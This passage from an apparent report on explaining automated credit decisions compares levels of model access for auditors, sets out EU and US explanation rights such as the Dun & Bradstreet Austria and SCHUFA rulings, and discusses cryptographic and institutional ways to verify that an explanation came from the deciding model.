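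Small models with ten labelled fields and a planted tree are also much simpler than a large model reading a loan file, where the relevant facts may be implicit or spread over many sentences. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such an easy setting are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. That is plausible for these versions of the tools, but a large model might represent a naturally learned rule differently from one added by brief extra training. An AI agent spent about 25 hours trying to improve the results, but it gained only 1 to 2 points of accuracy over RelP and found no new source of information.

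### Comparing the levels of access

The evidence for each level of access comes from different models and tasks, so the gains in the table cannot be compared directly.

| Access | What it permits | Cost | Best evidence of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, hard labels | Counterfactuals, anchors, counting a language model's answers | 8 queries to find an income cutoff; thousands for an anchor; 1,600 answers for a 15-sentence file | One query can confirm that a counterfactual works |
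| Black-box, scores or log-probabilities | Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values with much less sampling | One query per feature for leave-one-out; often thousands for the others | 16 queries instead of 1,600 for the same file |
| Grey-box, probabilities for any supplied text | Attributing a whole paragraph; averaging over every word that could fill a gap | About 32 altered prompts for ContextCite; about two million for the score of Shilpika and colleagues | In the biography test on Llama, a faithfulness gap of 0.149 for LIME, against 0.131 with text alone |
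| Gradients, supplied remotely or computed from the weights | Exact slopes, integrated gradients, RelP | One backward pass per gradient; some risk of revealing the model | In Pando, accuracy up from 75.0% to 79.7% and the field score from 61.6% to 78.4% |
| Activations and other internal values | Logit lens, sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing | Tools built for each model | No reliable gain in Pando |
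| White-box, weights and further training | Exact Shapley values for trees; any internal experiment | Risk of theft; computing power for retraining | For 10,745 hospital visits, TreeSHAP avoided an estimated two days of processor time |
| Training data as well | Conditional replacement, remove-and-retrain, tracing a decision to records | Privacy; repeated training | Proxies of the target's design predicted the effects of retraining with correlations of 0.17 to 0.46 |

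For a model with few features, getting scores instead of only labels probably matters most, and adding gradients then brings little except speed. For a large image, an explanation may be impossible without access to gradients.

Weights are most valuable when they allow a calculation or an experiment that queries cannot replace. An auditor should therefore ask for the trees if a bank uses decision trees. If the bank uses a small neural network, the auditor should first ask for scores and enough queries to test specific changes.

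## Explanations supplied by the model's owner

An auditor may be able to ask a bank for scores or decision trees, but a rejected applicant usually just gets a letter and depends on whatever explanation the bank chooses or is legally required to give.

The bank can use any explanation method on its own model, but it may not want the explanation to be informative. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a bank has an incentive to give an explanation that nobody can contest, because the applicant could use a more revealing one to prove discrimination in court. Researchers have shown that owners can produce misleading explanations of their models' decisions. Owners also have a legitimate reason to be cautious, because detailed explanations can reveal parts of a model. Applicants can rarely check the explanations they receive, because looking for inconsistencies requires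 many decisions and their explanations, and an applicant normally has only one of each.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to the personal data that companies hold about them. If a company makes a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 lets people contest many of these decisions and ask for a human to intervene. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

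The leading ruling on this question is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, contradicted the decision by suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

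An expert appointed by an Austrian court listed what the company should disclose: CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, CK could have recalculated her score and checked whether the company applied its rule consistently.

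The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the actual assessment differed from the one described to CK, the company also had to explain the difference.

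The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual, which the bank can find by searching its own model. For the refused loan, the letter could state that:

- an income of €48,000 would have led to approval
- repaying both loans would have led to approval
- removing the missed payment alone would not.

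The applicant learns much more from these statements than from the first alone, which would not reveal that the bank had counted a missed payment. A single counterfactual may therefore not meet the Court's requirement that people understand which of their data the company used.

The ruling does not give applicants a way to check the explanation, although the Austrian court had worried that companies could provide false information if applicants couldn't check it. The Court of Justice confirmed that people may check whether their personal data are correct, but it did not grant a general right to the technical information needed to test an explanation against the model. A false explanation would breach the company's duty to describe what it actually did, but the applicant might never find out.

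### Trade secrets and the SCHUFA rulings

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it did not have to disclose more because of a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access to personal data when disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

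A company therefore can't end a dispute by claiming secrecy, but it can delay the outcome. A legal commentary, *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest decisions, because it excludes in-depth technical information and introduces a burdensome balancing procedure. An Austrian court had already found in CK's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the Court of Justice clarified what the company had to explain to her, and few people would pursue a refused phone contract for that long.

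Credit scoring often involves two companies, a credit bureau and a lender, and each can claim that the other is responsible for explaining a decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A credit bureau therefore can't avoid the duty to explain just because the lender sends the refusal.

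On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four claims for more information from SCHUFA. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA won all four appeals, but that the court rejected its general claim of secrecy in the written reasons. If a score really determined whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. These types include past payment defaults, recent credit activity and the length of the person's credit history.

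The court sent the cases back to Dresden, where judges must now examine each score separately. It found two of the claimants' requests too vague and questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, notes that SCHUFA does not have to provide further information for now, but that the ruling strengthens consumers' position on proof. In its written reasons, the court criticised six regional appeal courts for demanding too much evidence from consumers, who can rarely know how much a bank relied on a score.

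Attributions grouped by data type, such as the Shapley values for the refused loan, could meet much of the duty described in the German ruling. To explain accurately how it weighed the data, the bank would also have to mention the interaction between loans and missed payments.

### Consumer credit, high-risk AI and US notices

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive requires explanations for more credit decisions than Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR does. The requirement applies when the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so it can apply even when an employee makes the final decision. Article 18(8) entitles the consumer to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their view and ask for a review.

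According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), these rules apply from 20 November 2026. A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 20 November 2025. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) shows that Germany's parliament was still considering its bill in April 2026.

The meaning of "logic" remains unclear. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) recounts that courts in Amsterdam and Austria interpreted similar wording in the GDPR as requiring only the weights that apply across all cases, but an adviser to the Court of Justice thought people should also learn the reasons for their own result. In Górski's example, income has half the weight overall, but credit history decides one applicant's case. An explanation based only on the overall weights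 would mislead that applicant.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. A person affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements are in a different chapter, so the effect on Article 86 depends on the amended text.

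The date may matter little for loans. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive already does so for credit scoring. Article 86 would then matter more for other decisions, such as recruitment.

In the United States, the federal Regulation B has long required lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can request them. Lenders can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary also allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

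The commentary also describes ways to choose the reasons, such as finding the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the cutoff. This is in effect an attribution that uses those people as the reference. The choice of reference can change which reasons the notice gives. In the loan example, income is the main reason for refusal when the applicant is compared with the reference applicant, but with zeros as the reference, income counts in the applicant's favour and would not appear as a reason.

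None of these laws names a method such as LIME or SHAP, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Law | What the person should learn | Explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | How the company used their data to reach the result | A list of the data used, with counterfactuals for the main items |
| The same article, as applied to SCHUFA | How the bureau rated and weighed each type of data | Attributions by data type, with the reference and any important interactions |
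| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The logic, risks and effects of the automated processing | A general description of the model, plus attributions and counterfactuals for the case |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | An account of how staff used the output, plus the main factors |
| US Regulation B | The principal reasons for refusal | The few attributions that lowered the score most |

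The legal wording allows weak explanations. A US notice that lists "income" and "number of loans" may satisfy the rule without telling the applicant what income would have been enough. A European letter with one counterfactual may tell the applicant what to change but not what the bank counted against them. The bank could easily provide both kinds of explanation, because it can query its own model freely.

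### When a lawful explanation does not help

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with pointing out in 2017 that an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation if the person affected can't use it to contest, correct or object. Several works from 2026 develop this criticism.

Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" when they satisfy transparency rules without giving consumers anything they can act on. For example, a bank might tell someone that being 55 contributed 40 per cent to a refusal. Górski reports that lawyers in earlier experiments found the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP unfamiliar and did not know how to interpret it. Banks often use these methods mainly to help developers improve their models.

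Górski wants banks to justify their decisions instead, by setting out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them to the result. We expect this from judges, without asking what happened in their brains as they reached a verdict. Such a justification would give the applicant something to dispute, but it could be plausible without being faithful to how the bank reached its decision. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, but acknowledges that they sometimes invent facts. A justification therefore needs a test of fidelity, just as a language model's own stated reasons do.

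Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors can at most reveal an error somewhere near the applicant's case, even when combined with correct intuitions about how a good model should behave. Suppose the bank refuses someone with an income of €47,900 but would have approved them at €48,000. If two such similar people deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the counterfactual does not show which.

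They recommend giving people other evidence, such as proof that the bank used incorrect data, combined with a limited number of queries to check whether the correct data would change the decision. In the loan example, removing a wrongly recorded missed payment raises the score only to 14, so the refusal stands. If the same clerical error had also added one of the loans, correcting both entries would raise the score to 22 and reverse the decision.

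Training other, equally good models provides another kind of evidence. If 70 out of 100 refuse the applicant and 30 approve, at least 30 per cent of the models must be wrong about that person, because either the approvals or the refusals are incorrect. This split shows that the outcome depends partly on which of the equally good models the bank happened to choose, but it does not mean that the bank's refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

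Finally, an applicant could submit relevant facts that the model did not consider, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. This may be the most useful option when the model is inaccurate or its data are limited, but someone at the bank has to assess the new evidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to evidence of these kinds. The Court of Justice did not go that far in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which does not mention access to queries or alternative models. Freiesleben and colleagues also acknowledge that training more models and reviewing new evidence would be expensive, and that queries could expose proprietary information. Allowing each refused applicant a few queries would limit that risk while still answering the question that matters most for a factual error.

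Most research meant to connect law and explanation methods fails to do so, according to a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, as described by SmarterArticles. One attempt, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), translates legal requirements into properties such as faithfulness, robustness and complexity, then ranks methods by them. Such a ranking could help a company choose a method, but not check the explanation given to a particular applicant.

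*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that legal explanations require causes and justifications that most machine learning systems can't meaningfully provide. That seems too pessimistic for some important questions. If an applicant asks whether correcting an error would have changed the result, the bank can answer by querying its model once, however complicated the model is.

A modest improvement would be to state the limits of each explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching plain-language statements of what a reader can and cannot conclude, based on mathematical guarantees for that explanation. For the loan, a card could state that the current model would have approved the application at an income of €48,000 with the rest of the form unchanged, but that the bank may update the model before the applicant reapplies.

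### Proving that an explanation came from the model

Even a useful explanation may not describe the model that made the decision. Cryptography can address part of this problem. In a *commitment*, the bank publishes a short string computed from the model's weights. The string does not reveal the weights, but it makes any later substitution detectable. If the bank publishes one commitment for all applicants, they can also check that it is using the same model for everyone.

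A commitment fixes the model but does not prove that an explanation came from it. For that, the bank can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that someone performed a calculation correctly on secret numbers without revealing the numbers. ExpProof combines both techniques with LIME:

1. The bank commits to the model's weights and a secret random number. The settings for LIME are either public or part of the commitment.
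2. The applicant submits their data and another random number.
3. The two random numbers together determine the altered copies that LIME uses, so neither side can choose them.
4. The bank returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

The proof covers the sampling, the model's output for every altered copy, and the fit of the linear model. Repeating the fitting procedure inside the proof would be slow, so the bank instead supplies numbers that establish a lower limit on the quantity the procedure minimises. A solution that comes close to that limit must be close to the best possible one.

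Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three datasets about income and credit. The table gives the results for neural networks, with normally distributed noise and equal weights for all copies. BorderLIME first finds a nearby input that gets the opposite decision and explains the model there. This helps when an applicant is so far from the cutoff that all the ordinary copies would get the same decision.

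| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The slowest version of standard LIME took about 1.5 minutes to prove. A bank could easily take that long over a loan decision, and the applicant can check the proof almost instantly. But the networks were small, with two layers of 16 units and well under a thousand weights, and each explanation used only 300 altered copies. The random forests had five or six trees, whereas many credit models have hundreds. The proving times do not show that the method is practical for a large credit model, let alone a language model with billions of weights.

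Proving a counterfactual should take less work than proving a LIME explanation, because it requires the model's output for only the original application and the changed one. Like a query, such a proof would not show whether a smaller change would also have worked.

ExpProof guarantees that the bank followed the stated procedure on the committed model, but not that the procedure produces a faithful explanation. LIME can fit the model poorly near the applicant, and the proof would still be valid as long as the bank calculated that fit correctly. Fixing the settings in advance prevents the bank from adjusting them for each applicant, but the bank still chooses them. The proof also can't show that the model is fair or that the application data are correct. If the missed payment is a clerical error, the proof would still be valid. The guarantee doesn't cover the model's training either, and Yadav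 and colleagues point to separate work on proofs of training.

### Secure environments and inspection

A *secure enclave* is an isolated area of a computer's processor. It can run an explanation program on a confidential model and produce a signed statement identifying both. It runs the calculation in the ordinary way, so it can handle much larger models than current zero-knowledge proofs can. However, the applicant or auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. The statement also does not show that the bank used the same model for the original decision, unless the bank also ran the model in the enclave for that decision.

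An auditor could also run their own analysis in the enclave, so they would depend less on the bank's choice of explanation method. Like ExpProof, the enclave can't verify that the input data are true or that the chosen analysis is suitable.

Courts and regulators can investigate those questions. Under the GDPR, a supervisory authority can obtain all the information it needs from a company, and the authority's staff must keep confidential information secret. The EU's trade secrets directive provides a model for protecting such information in court. In trade secret disputes, judges can restrict access to documents and hearings to a small group that includes at least one person from each side, then publish the judgment without the secret passages.

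An inspector with this access can compare the bank's records with the applicant's documents, submit corrected data to the model, and examine how employees used its output. These checks can reveal problems that a cryptographic proof would not, such as a wrong record or an unsuitable explanation. But their quality depends on the inspector's expertise, time and access, and the applicant may have to accept the conclusion without seeing the evidence. An inspection also covers only the model the bank provides. Without a commitment, the inspector needs other evidence, such as reliable records, to show that this model made the decision.

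A regulator could therefore inspect a committed model once, and each applicant could then use a proof to check that their decision came from that model. The bank would need a new commitment whenever it updated the model, and the regulator would have to decide which updates required another inspection.
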